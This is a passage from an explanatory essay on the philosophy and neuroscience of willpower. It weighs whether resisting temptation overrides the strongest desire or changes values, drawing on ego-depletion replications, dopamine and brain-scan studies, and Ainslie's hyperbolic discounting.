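The first figure is evidence that the ratings were a poor guide to what people would do. People failed to act on almost three in ten of their "irresistible" desires without trying to resist, though in some cases they may have had no opportunity. So although the second figure seems to show people resisting very strong desires most of the time, it may be weak evidence for willpower.

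### Does willpower always serve the better option?

James observed that people talk of conquering their temptations, but drunkards never say they have overcome their sobriety, and cowards never say they have conquered their courage. Sripada similarly observes that people use willpower to support their judgement about what to do, and never to support a temptation against it. He uses this as evidence for his account, because it is what we would expect if only the deliberative system can start the use of willpower.

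He thinks rival theories have trouble explaining this asymmetry. In his example, a man most wants to keep to his diet but also wants some cake. If a self-command can help whichever desire is weaker, the man might order himself to eat the cake and so overcome his desire to diet, which would be very odd.

Mele replies with the case of Bruce, a boy who has decided to break into a neighbour's house with some other Cub Scouts, although he judges it best not to. When the time comes he is frightened, but he masters his fear and picks the lock. Bruce seems to have used self-control to do what he thought he should not do.

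Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, argues that such cases are common. One of his examples is Jenny, a professional athlete whose injuries have convinced her that retiring would be best. She can afford to retire, but she keeps training through the pain and follows a strict diet and sleep schedule. On Koi's view, people exercise self-control when they bring their behaviour into line with an intention despite a competing motivation, whether or not they think the intention is good.

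Koi also counts it as self-control when someone keeps to a plan without having ranked their options. For example, Andy has time to do either the dishes or the laundry, judges neither better, and decides on the dishes. On his way to the kitchen he feels like doing the laundry instead, but he coaxes himself into keeping to his plan.

We could try to save the asymmetry by describing these people differently, for example by saying that Bruce thought it best, all things considered, to be brave in front of his friends. Koi answers that we can redescribe the standard examples in the same way. A dieter who refuses cake may really value the cake more, and be giving in to social pressure to be thin. If we may always invent a further aim, we can describe any act of self-control as either following a person's judgement or opposing it.

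These cases are awkward for Sripada. He can't easily say that Bruce's intention triggered his willpower, because he believes that people form an intention to do something only if they judge that it is the thing to do. Bruce seems to have formed one while judging the opposite.

The override picture could be revised on this point and still survive. In Richard Holton's theory, willpower supports people's resolutions, regardless of what they now judge best. Mele suggests a similar repair, in which only commitments, which may be judgements or intentions, can start the regulation of a desire. The important division would then be between commitments and desires. A weaker desire could still defeat a stronger one if the person had committed herself to acting on the weaker one.

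Koi's definition of self-control leaves open whether it involves acting on a weaker desire, and he does not claim that it does. Bruce's fear may have been weaker than his desire to be accepted, and Andy's urge to do the laundry was probably slight. Koi thinks that self-control is harder when people don't believe they have chosen the better option, partly because they lack the extra motivation that belief would have given them. If so, success depends at least partly on how motivated people are to do what they intend, as we would expect on the low-influence picture.

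### When one system takes over

*Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* agrees that the mind contains several systems for making decisions, but argues that this is why nobody can override their strongest desire. It draws on research into how people and animals learn from rewards, which distinguishes three systems. The hardwired system makes an animal approach good things and withdraw from bad ones. The deliberative system works out where different sequences of actions would lead, as a chess player does. The habitual system relies on how well actions have turned out before, so a Londoner can take her usual route home without comparing it with others.

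Researchers can tell the deliberative system and habit apart by making a reward less attractive. For example, they train a rat to work for a food and then let it eat so much of that food that it no longer wants any. If the rat stops working, it was relying on the deliberative system, and if it carries on, it was relying on habit.

Since the systems may favour different actions, something has to determine which of them controls behaviour. On a leading theory, each system makes a rough estimate of how good the options are and estimates how accurate its own answer is likely to be. The system with the highest expected accuracy takes over and the others shut down. The person then does what that system values most. Since no other system is still running to override it, synchronic self-control, in the strict sense of acting against one's strongest desire, is impossible.

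This conclusion depends on how we identify the strongest desire. Suppose a woman's deliberative system gives walking home by the river a value of 8, and her habitual system gives taking her usual bus a value of 5. The habitual system has the higher expected accuracy, so she takes the bus. The option with the lower value seems to have won. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* replies that once the deliberative system has shut down, the river walk is no longer what she values most. But if her strongest desire is whatever the winning system favours, Reid's complaint that the claim is true by definition applies again.

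This would not be a case of willpower anyway, because the woman does not choose which system takes over. The theory may therefore still count against Mike's kind of self-control, but it has trouble explaining his fear. A pounding heart is a hardwired response. If Mike stays on the sofa because his deliberative system has taken over, we would expect the hardwired system to have shut down, yet his heart presumably keeps pounding. Perhaps a system can lose control of what a person does while still affecting the body, but then we need to know why it could not also keep producing a desire to flee.

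### Lesions and ego depletion

If willpower is a separate power, something should be able to damage it or wear it out without changing what a person wants, as Sally's pill does. Brendan Dill and Richard Holton, in *The Addict in Us All* (2014), use evidence of this kind to argue for two systems, one that produces desires and one that controls them. They appeal to the effects of brain lesions and to ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while.

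Damage to the frontal lobes can leave people acting on impulses they would once have checked, as we would expect if the damage had destroyed a power of control. But an injury is seldom as selective as the imaginary pill. A man who spends his savings after a frontal injury may have lost the power to restrain himself, or he may care less about being poor. To support the override picture, researchers would have to show that his desires were as strong as before.

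In the best-known study of ego depletion, from 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues seated hungry students in a room that smelled of freshly baked cookies and told some of them to eat only radishes. These students later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for those who had eaten the sweets. In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined the results of 83 studies and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a depleted person would do worse than a rested one about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

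Much larger studies, planned and registered in advance, have found far less:

| Replication | Laboratories | Participants | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |

Only the last of these effects was statistically significant in the main analysis. Even if that effect is real, a depleted person would do worse than a rested one only about 53 per cent of the time. Kathleen Vohs and her colleagues calculated that their data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of the size they had thought plausible.

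These results remove one of Dill and Holton's two supports for their view, but they do not show that willpower doesn't exist, because a power need not weaken with use. Koi notes that research on ego depletion inspired Holton's account, but that Holton allowed that willpower might be something else, such as a skill. Koi sees no evidence for any single faculty behind self-control, and thinks people rely on a mixture of processes. A large depletion effect would not have settled the dispute either, because people who have just forced themselves to eat radishes may simply care less about solving the experimenter's puzzle.

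### Many small acts of control

Sripada (2020) returns to the subject in *The atoms of self-control* with a more detailed account of what willpower does. He recalls an ancient comparison of the mind to a charioteer with unruly horses. Philosophers have written a great deal about the charioteer, who stands for reason, and the horses, which stand for the passions, but much less about the reins the charioteer uses to control the horses.

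He bases his account of the reins on simple laboratory tasks. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. They tend to read the word instead. In the anti-saccade task, people see a cross move to one side of a screen and have to look to the other side. Even after hundreds of trials, they feel their eyes drawn towards the cross and have to stop themselves each time.

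Sripada calls the brief state behind such a tendency a response pulse. It usually lasts a few hundred milliseconds and produces its response unless something intervenes. People can intervene by stopping a movement, directing their attention elsewhere, or pushing a thought or memory out of mind. Sripada calls these control actions.

A craving or a fear lasts much longer than a single response pulse, but on Sripada's account it influences what people do largely by producing a stream of these pulses. Mike's fear might produce a pulse to jump up, then one to stare at the dog's teeth, then one to remember being bitten. He resists his fear by stopping these pulses one after another. People never directly control anything larger, such as the fear itself.

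This helps explain why a long temptation is so hard to resist. Suppose Mike has a pulse to jump up every two seconds for three minutes, or 90 pulses in all. If he has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, his chance of stopping them all is only about 40 per cent. If he improves to 99.9 per cent, it rises to about 91 per cent. A small gain in skill could make him much more likely to stay on the sofa, even if his desires were no different.

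The new account does not need a weaker desire to win. Someone doing the Stroop task wants to name the ink colour, and we have no reason to think she ever wants more strongly to read the word. She has a tendency to read it, which will take effect unless she stops it, and she stops it because she wants to get the answer right. Mike could be in the same position. His desire to stay might be stronger the whole time, while his fear keeps producing pulses that he has to stop. He would still have to struggle for several minutes, and it would still feel like an effort.

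The account is also compatible with the override picture. A response pulse resembles a desire to do something at once, and Mike's fear might make him want most to flee, even while he blocks each attempt. Control actions explain how he could keep himself on the sofa, but to explain why he would do so while wanting more to leave, Sripada would still need something like his earlier claim that fear does not count when a person decides whether to resist.

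## Does the brain resist temptation with a second force or by changing values?

When Mike makes himself stay on the sofa, a separate process in his brain may be holding back his fear while fear is still his strongest motive, as the override picture requires. Or his brain may be changing how much he values staying and leaving, until he wants to stay more than he wants to leave.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, debated a related question with Byrnes in the comments on Byrnes's post about base and honourable motivations. Alexander thinks that "noble" motives, such as wanting to study, come from different parts of the brain than "base" ones, such as hunger, and that people need willpower because the two kinds compete. Byrnes thinks the brain evaluates both kinds in the same way.

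### Motives as weighted evidence

In *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower*, Alexander presents his theory and rejects several others, including the idea that the feeling of effort makes people aware of what else they could be doing with their time. If it did, he asks, why would ten hours of a computer game feel effortless while five seconds of putting away dishes feels so hard?

In Alexander's own theory, three processes compete to determine what a person does. The first is a prior for staying still. In statistics, a prior is how likely something seems before the evidence comes in, and here it means that a person with no reason to move stays where she is. Alexander points out that someone sitting down may be willing to wiggle a finger for one second but not to roll on the floor for one second, although neither takes noticeable time or money. The second process, reinforcement learning, favours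 whatever has brought the most reward in the past. The third is conscious reasoning about the right thing to do.

Each process supplies evidence to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. The basal ganglia combine this evidence much as the brain combines unclear sights and sounds into a perception, and the action with the strongest overall evidence is chosen. Alexander thinks dopamine, a chemical messenger, represents how much evidence there is for each action.

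He gives no numbers, but suppose that a student's conscious reasoning supplies 5 units of evidence for doing her homework, her past rewards supply 6 for playing a game, and the prior for staying still is worth 2. Suppose also that a stimulant raises the evidence from conscious reasoning by half, and that a very high dose of an antipsychotic drug divides the evidence for both activities by four:

| Condition | Homework | Game | Staying still |
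|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Stimulant | 7.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Very high dose of an antipsychotic | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |

Stimulants increase dopamine in the frontal cortex, where Alexander thinks most conscious reasoning takes place, so the student does her homework. Antipsychotics decrease dopamine, and at the very high doses that doctors no longer use, patients might sit motionless in a chair, without getting up to eat or shifting to avoid pressure sores.

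The theory would also explain why some alcoholics stop drinking only after they "hit bottom". If past rewards supply 20 units of evidence for drinking and good reasons to stop supply only 12, those reasons will make no difference. Losing a job and a marriage might raise the 12 to 22, enough to outweigh the 20.

In all these cases, the person takes the option with the most evidence. If we treat the weighted evidence for an action as the strength of a person's motive, Alexander's theory is consistent with the low-influence picture, even though it divides motives into two kinds. The student's noble motive to do her homework is weaker before she takes the stimulant, but by the time she does the homework, it has become her strongest motive.

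### Stimulants, tiredness and itches

Alexander uses the effects of drugs to argue against Byrnes. He finds noble choices easier to make on stimulants, and harder when he is drunk, tired, sick or stressed. He doubts that alcohol merely makes him forget why the noble choice is worthwhile. He thinks it more likely that the two kinds of motive have different sources, and that stimulants strengthen the influence of one source while alcohol weakens it.

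Byrnes replied that plans become less attractive the more concentration they require. He thinks this effect grows when a person is tired, so a student who does her homework in the morning may prefer an easy game at night. Stimulants would reduce the effect. He added that looking for a more attractive way to think about homework also takes concentration, so a tired person will give up sooner, and a very drunk one may be unable to concentrate on anything.

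We could tell these explanations apart by looking at base plans that take concentration and noble plans that don't. If Byrnes is right, a stimulant should make a difficult strategy game more attractive too, so a student choosing between that game and her homework may be no more likely to choose the homework. If Alexander is right, the stimulant should make the homework more attractive relative to the game. Similarly, Byrnes's penalty would not make a tired man less willing to donate £20 by pressing a button, because this is noble but takes almost no concentration.

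Alexander also argued that hunger seems to be much the same in people as in lizards, so it would make sense for hunger to have a different source from the desire to study. Byrnes answered that wanting the respect of people we respect is also an animal instinct, though people identify with it more readily than with hunger.

Alexander also objected that lying in a warm bed is a more pleasant thought than going to the gym. Much as he had with Alice, Byrnes reasoned that if someone drives to the gym anyway, the thought of having exercised must have been appealing enough to make up the difference. Reid's objection applies here too.

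One of Alexander's examples is an itch during meditation. He wants to stay still, and it feels to him as if some sensory region keeps pushing him to scratch while his conscious mind makes an effort to resist. He still needs that effort long after he has run out of new ways to describe his plan to stay still.

Byrnes thinks itches are special because the brainstem detects them directly, as it does pokes and flashing lights, and forces the planning parts of the brain to pay attention. The meditator has to concentrate hard to keep thinking about not scratching, and the itch is unpleasant while he does. Byrnes suggests that this combination of concentration and unpleasantness may be all it takes for something to feel like effort.

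He then asks us to imagine an itch that makes the whole body hurt for 30 seconds whenever we scratch it. We would resist scratching in much the same way, although avoiding pain is as basic a motive as relieving an itch. This is a good reply to the idea that willpower requires a noble motive opposing a base one. But it doesn't show how people resist scratching, because a separate process could hold back the urge whether they were trying to meditate or to avoid pain.

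### Dopamine and mental work

*Dopamine promotes cognitive effort by biasing the benefits versus costs* (Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2020) studied how a stimulant affects people's willingness to do mental work. Fifty young adults tried a memory task in which they saw a series of items and said whether each one matched the item a set number of steps earlier. Westbrook chose this task because it feels awful, according to Inverse's *Ritalin study explains the relationship between dopamine and achieving goals*. The participants then chose between repeating a hard version for more money and an easy version for less.

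The researchers used brain scans to measure how readily each person produced dopamine in the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives signals from the cortex. The participants made their choices after taking a placebo, methylphenidate (the stimulant in Ritalin) or sulpiride (an antipsychotic that blocks one type of dopamine receptor). People who produced dopamine more readily were more willing to do the hard task. Methylphenidate also made people more willing, mainly those who produced dopamine less readily.

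Dopamine seemed to give the benefits of the work more weight and its costs less. Suppose a woman values the extra money at 2 units and the extra effort costs her 2.5, so she turns down the hard task. If the drug raises the weight of the benefit by a fifth and lowers that of the cost by a tenth, the benefit becomes 2.4 and the cost 2.25, and she accepts. If the effort had cost her 6, she would still refuse. Westbrook, Frank and Cools report in a later review, *A mosaic of cost–benefit control over cortico-striatal circuitry*, that dopamine's effects were clearest when the participant valued the two offers nearly equally, as we would expect from the margin rule.

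On the whole, these results favour Byrnes. Both options were versions of the same task, and people did both for money, so the stimulant didn't need to strengthen a noble motive against a base one. But the stimulant also made the benefits count for more, which Byrnes's penalty on concentration doesn't cover. Alexander could reply that people have to reason consciously to decide that the money is worth the effort. He would have more trouble explaining the role of the striatum, since he attributed the effect of stimulants mainly to the frontal cortex. However, the review does not rule out that dopamine also acts in the frontal cortex.

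A choice between work and leisure is more like Alexander's example of homework and computer games. The review describes a study in which people could do a memory task for more money or have free time for less. Methylphenidate again made them more likely to choose work, but this time its effect was greatest in people who produced dopamine more readily. The review speculates that different parts of the striatum deal with different kinds of costs and benefits.

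Findings about individual differences in dopamine are also mixed. In an earlier study of 14 people, the effect of a promised reward on performance in the Stroop task depended on how readily they produced dopamine. Hofmans, van den Bosch and colleagues (2020), in *The cognitive effects of a promised bonus do not depend on dopamine synthesis capacity*, did not find this in 44 new participants. According to *Catecholaminergic modulation of the cost of cognitive control in healthy older adults*, it is well established that dopamine makes people and animals more willing to make physical effort, but its role in decisions about mental effort is less clear.

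A larger experiment is relevant to Alexander's claim that stimulants favour conscious reasoning over reinforcement learning. In *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) had 100 people learn by trial and error which of three buttons went with each picture, with two to five pictures to learn at a time. With two pictures, people can remember the right answers, but with five they have to rely more on gradual learning from rewards.

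If stimulants mainly strengthened deliberate thought, we might expect people on methylphenidate to rely more on memory. Their reliance on memory did not change significantly. Instead, they improved more with each correct answer, as we would expect if the drug helped them learn from rewards. This is only weak evidence against Alexander, because remembering which button to press is very different from working out that one ought to study. Sulpiride made people rely less on memory, which fits his view of antipsychotics better.

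Evidence from outside dopamine research also supports the idea that self-control has a cost. In *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2013) combined earlier brain-imaging results and found an anatomical link between self-control and how the brain registers the cost of mental effort. As they predicted, people who strongly avoided mental effort also had poor self-control. Byrnes's penalty would explain this. But Kool and colleagues were testing an economic model in which two "selves" with different preferences share one mind, so a cost of self-control is also compatible with a divided mind.

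### Self-control as an ordinary choice

Berkman, Hutcherson and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Control as Value-Based Choice*, argue that "there is nothing unique about self-control". They think people who resist temptation are choosing the option they value most, just as they do when choosing between two shirts. The value of an option is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by a weight:

value = (w1 × attribute 1) + (w2 × attribute 2) + ...

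The attributes can include taste, health, money, effort and other people's approval, and their weights vary with the person and the situation. Suppose a man gives a burger 9 for taste and 2 for health, and a salad 5 for taste and 8 for health. If taste has a weight of 1 and health a weight of 0.5, the burger is worth 10 and the salad 9, so he orders the burger. If a friend mentions his blood pressure and the weight of health rises to 0.8, the burger is worth 10.6 and the salad 11.4, so he orders the salad, even though he still gives the burger 9 for taste.

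Someone resisting temptation might feel as if two parts of his mind were fighting. Berkman and colleagues suggest that this feeling arises because each option's value rises while he attends to it and falls while he attends to the other. In their view, effort is one more factor that lowers an option's overall value, not a sign of a second system.

Early brain-scan research seemed to support two systems, as Berkman and colleagues recount. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues found that when people made self-controlled choices, there was more activity in lateral prefrontal areas, towards the sides of the front of the brain, and less in areas associated with reward. But in 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher found that the reward areas could reflect the value of patient choices as well as impulsive ones. Surveys also suggest that people with more self-control value healthy behaviour differently.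 *How Does Self-Control Promote Health Behaviors?* cites an analysis of ten health behaviours in which self-control predicted people's attitudes towards them. Surveys like this can't establish whether self-control shaped the attitudes or the other way round.

The low-influence picture is almost built into this model, since people always choose the option with the most value. Berkman and colleagues acknowledge that the model could explain too much, because with so many possible attributes and changing weights, it is hard to predict what someone will do. If we can raise the weight of health whenever the man orders a salad, Reid's complaint applies again. We need a measure of value that does not depend on what he orders.

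### Dieters in the scanner

A signal in the brain might provide such a measure. Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, scanned dieters while they made choices about food. The participants rated 50 foods separately for health and taste. The researchers then picked a food that each participant had rated as neutral, and the participant chose between it and each of the others. At the end, participants had to eat what they had chosen on one randomly selected trial.

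The researchers compared 19 people who often turned down tasty, unhealthy foods with 18 who seldom did. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, increased with how strongly people preferred the food on offer. Rangel described this region in Engineering & Science (2009) as where the brain encodes how inclined a person is to make a particular choice, which is close to what motivational strength means. The signal reflected both taste and health in the self-controlled dieters, but only taste in the others.

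Hare and colleagues also found that part of the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) was more active when people successfully resisted temptation. They concluded that it changed the value signal so that health counted for more. If so, the dlPFC would be a second force of a kind, but it would work by changing which option the person valued most, not by making a weaker desire win.

In *Can we have a second helping?*, Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 80 people in the Netherlands, having published their plans in advance. Only six people met the original criteria for self-control, so the researchers relaxed the criteria and compared the 15 people who then qualified with the other 65. The self-controlled group chose liked but unhealthy foods 19 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the others.

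The value signal in the vmPFC appeared again. It reflected health in the self-controlled group and not in the other, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Hare and colleagues had not reported a test of that difference.

Scholz and colleagues did not confirm the finding about the dlPFC. Averaged over the whole region, activity was no greater when people resisted temptation than when they gave in. They could reproduce the original result only by selecting, for each person, the voxel (a tiny cube of the brain image) with the largest effect. This method is likely to produce an apparent effect even if there is no real one. If 100 voxels contained only independent random noise, the largest value would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. Scholz and colleagues also found an apparent effect when they used the method on white matter, which consists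 mostly of connecting fibres and should have no such role in self-control.

The researchers also looked for a connection between the dlPFC and the vmPFC. They did not find the expected pattern in the 15 self-controlled people, but found some evidence of it when they included all 59 people who had resisted at least once. With only 15 people in one group, they could have missed a real difference. They suggest that the self-controlled participants may have valued tempting foods less to begin with. If so, many of these participants were not overcoming a strong desire.

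Hare and colleagues measured the value of a food by how strongly people said yes or no to it when choosing, so a correlation between this measure and vmPFC activity shows only that the value signal went with the choice. The health and taste ratings are more useful because people gave them before choosing. If people turned down a food that produced a larger signal than the alternative, that would be evidence for the override picture, but neither study reports this.

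### When health comes to mind after taste

Even when people act on whatever has the most value so far, the order in which considerations come to mind can affect what they do. Berkman and colleagues use a type of model in which evidence for each option builds up, with some random variation, until the evidence for one reaches a threshold and the person acts. An option that gains value quickly at first may later fall behind one that gains more slowly, but a person with a low threshold or little time will tend to choose the faster one before that happens.

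Suppose that a woman is deciding whether to eat a slice of cake. Its taste adds 6 units every 100 milliseconds to a running total. Its effect on her health subtracts 8 units every 100 milliseconds, but only once she starts to take it into account. She eats the cake if the total reaches the threshold, and refuses if it falls as far below zero. Leaving out random variation, these are the results, with times measured from when taste starts to count:

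| When health starts to count | Threshold | Choice | Time of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 10 | Eats it | 167 ms |
| 100 ms | 10 | Refuses | 900 ms |
| 200 ms | 15 | Refuses | 1,550 ms |

Health has more weight than taste in every row, but in the top row she chooses the cake before health starts to count. She would have refused if health had started to count a tenth of a second earlier, or if she had been more cautious and waited for a total of 15.

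In 2015 Nicolette Sullivan and colleagues measured this kind of delay by tracking how people moved a computer mouse while choosing between foods. On average, taste began to influence their movements about 195 milliseconds before health did. Differences in this delay accounted for 13 to 39 per cent of the variation in people's self-control. We can't be sure that the delay caused failures of self-control, because someone who cares more about health may also think of it sooner.

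When the woman eats the cake, a weaker desire defeats a stronger one in one sense, because she cares more about her health than about the taste. But at 167 milliseconds, only the taste was inclining her to act, so her desire for the cake had more motivational strength at that moment. Byrnes could describe the case in the same way.

In this example speed helps the temptation, so the example explains failures of self-control better than successes. A weak honourable motive could also win by speed, if a polite guest said "no, thank you" out of habit before she noticed how good the cake looked. But people who struggle for several minutes have had plenty of time to take everything into account.

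### Cancelling an action at the last moment

People can also stop an action they have already prepared. In a stop-signal task, a participant presses a button as quickly as possible whenever an arrow appears. On a minority of trials, a tone sounds just after the arrow, and she has to stop herself from pressing.

Psychologists commonly describe this as a race between two processes. Suppose a woman would press the button 500 milliseconds after the arrow appears, and she needs 220 milliseconds to stop after hearing the tone. If the tone sounds at 200 milliseconds, she can stop by 420, so she doesn't press. If it sounds at 350, she could stop only at 570, and by then she has already pressed. Real response times vary, so people sometimes stop after late tones and fail to stop after early ones, but they stop less often as the tone gets later.

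This is a problem for the simplest version of the value-based model, in which a person acts as soon as the total reaches the threshold. To explain how she can still cancel the action after that, we need to add a stopping process. Sripada's account already has one, since his control actions stop response pulses before they take effect.

Shenhav (2017), in *The perils of losing control*, also denies that self-control is just another value-based decision. He starts by observing that some processes are more automatic than others, often because people have practised them heavily, and that less automatic processes need more control to work equally well. In the Stroop task, for example, people tend to read the word because they have had years of practice at reading, not because they value reading it more than naming the colour of the ink.

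However, a process that stops actions doesn't have to help a weaker desire defeat a stronger one. The woman who hears the tone has prepared a movement, but like Mele's driver who sees the dog, she has a stronger motive to cancel it than to make it.

The two models of self-control do make different predictions:

| What researchers could measure | If people resist by changing values | If people resist by blocking the action |
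|---|---|---|
| The value signal for a temptation as someone refuses it | Smaller than the signal for the alternative | Possibly still larger |
| The effect of disrupting control | Choices change because values do | Choices change but values stay the same |
| The effect of a late signal to stop | No effect once the total has reached the threshold | The action stops if there is enough time |

*Lateral Prefrontal Cortex and Self-Control in Intertemporal Choice*, a short report in *Nature Neuroscience*, describes a 2010 experiment that used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the lateral prefrontal cortex. People more often chose a smaller reward now over a larger one later when the pulses disrupted the left side, but not the right. The pulses did not change how people judged the value of immediate and delayed rewards, or how they chose between two delayed rewards.

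This finding is much like Sripada's example of the pill, which weakens Sally's ability to regulate her desires without changing the desires themselves. The finding is some of the best evidence that self-control involves more than how much people value their options. Berkman and colleagues could reply that the lateral prefrontal cortex affects the weights people use when they compare an immediate reward with a delayed one, and that judging the rewards separately may not reveal those weights.

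Even if the pulses did disrupt a separate power of control, that power may not have been helping a weaker desire. Suppose a woman values £20 today at 6 and £30 next month at 7. She normally waits for the £30, but takes the £20 after the pulses. If these values measure the strength of her desires, she normally acts on the stronger one, and acts on the weaker one only when her control fails. To support the override picture, we would need someone who valued the £20 more, normally waited for the £30 anyway, and stopped waiting when the pulses disrupted her control.

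## How can a desire that loses in the moment prevail over time?

A woman who takes a cigarette whenever a friend offers her one may still give up smoking if her desire to be healthy leads her to see less of the friends who smoke. The two accounts disagree about which desire can win at a single moment. But many desires conflict hundreds of times over the years, and a desire that would lose most of those conflicts can still affect how often they happen and what is at stake in each.

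### Acting while the rival is dormant

Suppose the woman badly wants a cigarette on Friday night, in a bar full of smokers, but hardly thinks about smoking at work on Tuesday morning. If she uses her coffee break on Tuesday to buy a cinema ticket for Friday, her desire to be healthy has to outweigh only a mild preference for the bar. This kind of diachronic self-control is also called precommitment. Chicago Booth Review's *Desire Dilemmas* (2013) gives a similar example of a smoker who is trying to quit and knows he might start again if he went to such a bar.

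Desires change partly because the sight and smell of things make us want them. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, who designed some of the first experiments on the subject, thinks that nearness in time also has an effect of its own. Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, cites experiments on people and other animals in which the value of a reward fell with delay along a hyperbola:

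V = A/(1 + kD)

V is what the reward is worth to someone now, A is what it would be worth if she could have it immediately, D is the delay, and k is how impatient she is.

Suppose that k is 1 per day for Helen, who has a bottle of wine at home. Drinking it would be worth 60 to her at the time, and feeling well the next day would be worth 100. Her preference depends on how far off the evening is:

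| Time until she could drink | Value of drinking | Value of feeling well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 15 | 20 |
| 1 day | 30 | 33.3 |
| 12 hours | 40 | 40 |
| None | 60 | 50 |

Her desire to feel well would lose in the evening, but it can win if she acts on it more than 12 hours earlier, for example by giving the bottle to a neighbour. She would have no reason to do this if both values fell by the same proportion for each day of delay, as economists have conventionally assumed. If they halved for each day, drinking would be worth 60 and feeling well 50 in the evening. Three days earlier, drinking would be worth 7.5 and feeling well 6.25, so she would prefer to drink all along.

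Precommitment works only if the immediate loss it involves is fairly small, though. With these figures, the value of feeling well exceeds the value of drinking by at most about 5 units, even at the best time to act, so Helen would keep the bottle if giving it away felt like an immediate loss of 6.

Both pictures allow for precommitment, since Helen acts on her stronger desire when she gives the bottle away.

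Not everyone seems to discount rewards in this way. Ainslie reports that about half of adults' choices about money better fit a pattern in which a reward's value falls by the same proportion with each day of delay. He thinks these adults have probably learned to compensate for an inborn tendency to discount hyperbolically, since children and animals discount this way.

### Treating many choices as one

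Sometimes Helen has not acted in advance and the bottle is already on the table. Ainslie thinks that she may still be able to resist if she treats tonight's choice as one of a series. Suppose she will face the same choice on four evenings, starting now. Drinking on all four is worth

60 + 60/2 + 60/3 + 60/4 = 125

If she abstains, each benefit comes a day later, so abstaining on all four is worth

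100/2 + 100/3 + 100/4 + 100/5 = 128.3

Tonight's drink is worth 60 to her now and tomorrow's clear head is worth 50, but four clear heads together are worth more than four drinks. This is because hyperbolic discounting reduces value steeply at first and then more gradually as the delay grows. Drinking is worth 10 units more on the first evening, but abstaining is worth 3.3, 5 and 5 units more on the next three. Over only three evenings, abstaining would be worth 108.3 and drinking 110, so she would still drink. If the values halved with each day of delay, drinking would be worth more on every evening, and adding evenings would not make abstaining worth more overall.

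Helen could do better still by drinking tonight and abstaining on the other three evenings, which is worth 138.3. But she could reason the same way tomorrow. Ainslie answers that people use their present choice to predict their later ones. If Helen drinks tonight, she will expect to drink tomorrow too and will then have less reason to hold out, so a lapse puts the benefits of the whole series at risk, not just one clear head.

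Drinking tonight gains her 10 units, while abstaining on all three of the other evenings is worth 13.3 units more than drinking on all three. If she will do one or the other, she should abstain tonight only if that raises her chance of abstaining later by more than 75 percentage points. In a series of ten evenings, 28 points would be enough. This partly answers Holton's doubt that a reasonable smoker would think everything depended on her next cigarette. In a long series, the smoker needs to believe only that the next cigarette will make a considerable difference.

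Ainslie illustrates the point with a thought experiment in which an angel tells a smoker that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She then has no reason to refuse the cigarette she is craving. She would also have little reason to refuse it if the angel had said she would never smoke again after today. Refusing seems worth the effort only if her future smoking is still in doubt.

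Ainslie compares this situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player may cooperate with or betray the other. The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that players can punish betrayal, but Helen can't retaliate against the person she was yesterday. Ainslie replies that she doesn't need to, because yesterday's lapse is evidence that she will lapse again, which weakens her reason to abstain today just as a wish to retaliate would.

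In experiments, rats became more patient when they chose several rewards at once, as the formula predicts, but similar experiments with people have had only modest results. In any case, the experimenters combined the choices for their subjects, whereas Helen has to combine her own. As evidence that people do this, Ainslie cites the sudden loss of confidence that dieters, smokers and drinkers often feel after a lapse. He also cites research in which alcoholics craved more alcohol after they believed they had drunk some, whether or not they had.

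A more direct test gave less support. Two hundred adults did long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart and predicted beforehand how much they would do. They showed little awareness that their performance on the first task would change what they expected of themselves on the second. Ainslie points out that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they may not have thought of their plans as resolutions.

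If Helen really treats the four evenings as one choice, she acts on the larger total, so bundling does not require a weaker desire to defeat a stronger one. Anyone who considered only tonight's drink and tomorrow's clear head would think that a desire of strength 50 had beaten one of strength 60.

### Suppression, resolve and habit

Ainslie calls this use of a larger series "resolve" and distinguishes it from suppression, in which a person keeps her attention away from a temptation or inhibits her valuation of it. He compares resolve to saving an unpopular proposal in a legislature by attaching it to a more popular bill, and suppression to saving it by holding the floor so that opponents can't speak. Helen uses resolve when she thinks of tonight as a test of whether she can stop drinking, and suppression when she turns up the television and tries not to look at the bottle.

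Suppression takes effort, and Ainslie thinks it can't last long, because sooner or later Helen will ask herself whether it is worth it. He also suggests why a weaker desire may seem to hold back a stronger one. When two options are nearly equal, their values fluctuate as the person thinks about them, so the one that is usually behind will sometimes be ahead. If it takes less to make Helen look away than to make her open the bottle, she may look away during one of these moments and again at the next. Her usually weaker desire would keep winning, but only because it was briefly the stronger one each time she acted on it. Byrnes explains how the man in bed starts concentrating on his train in much the same way.

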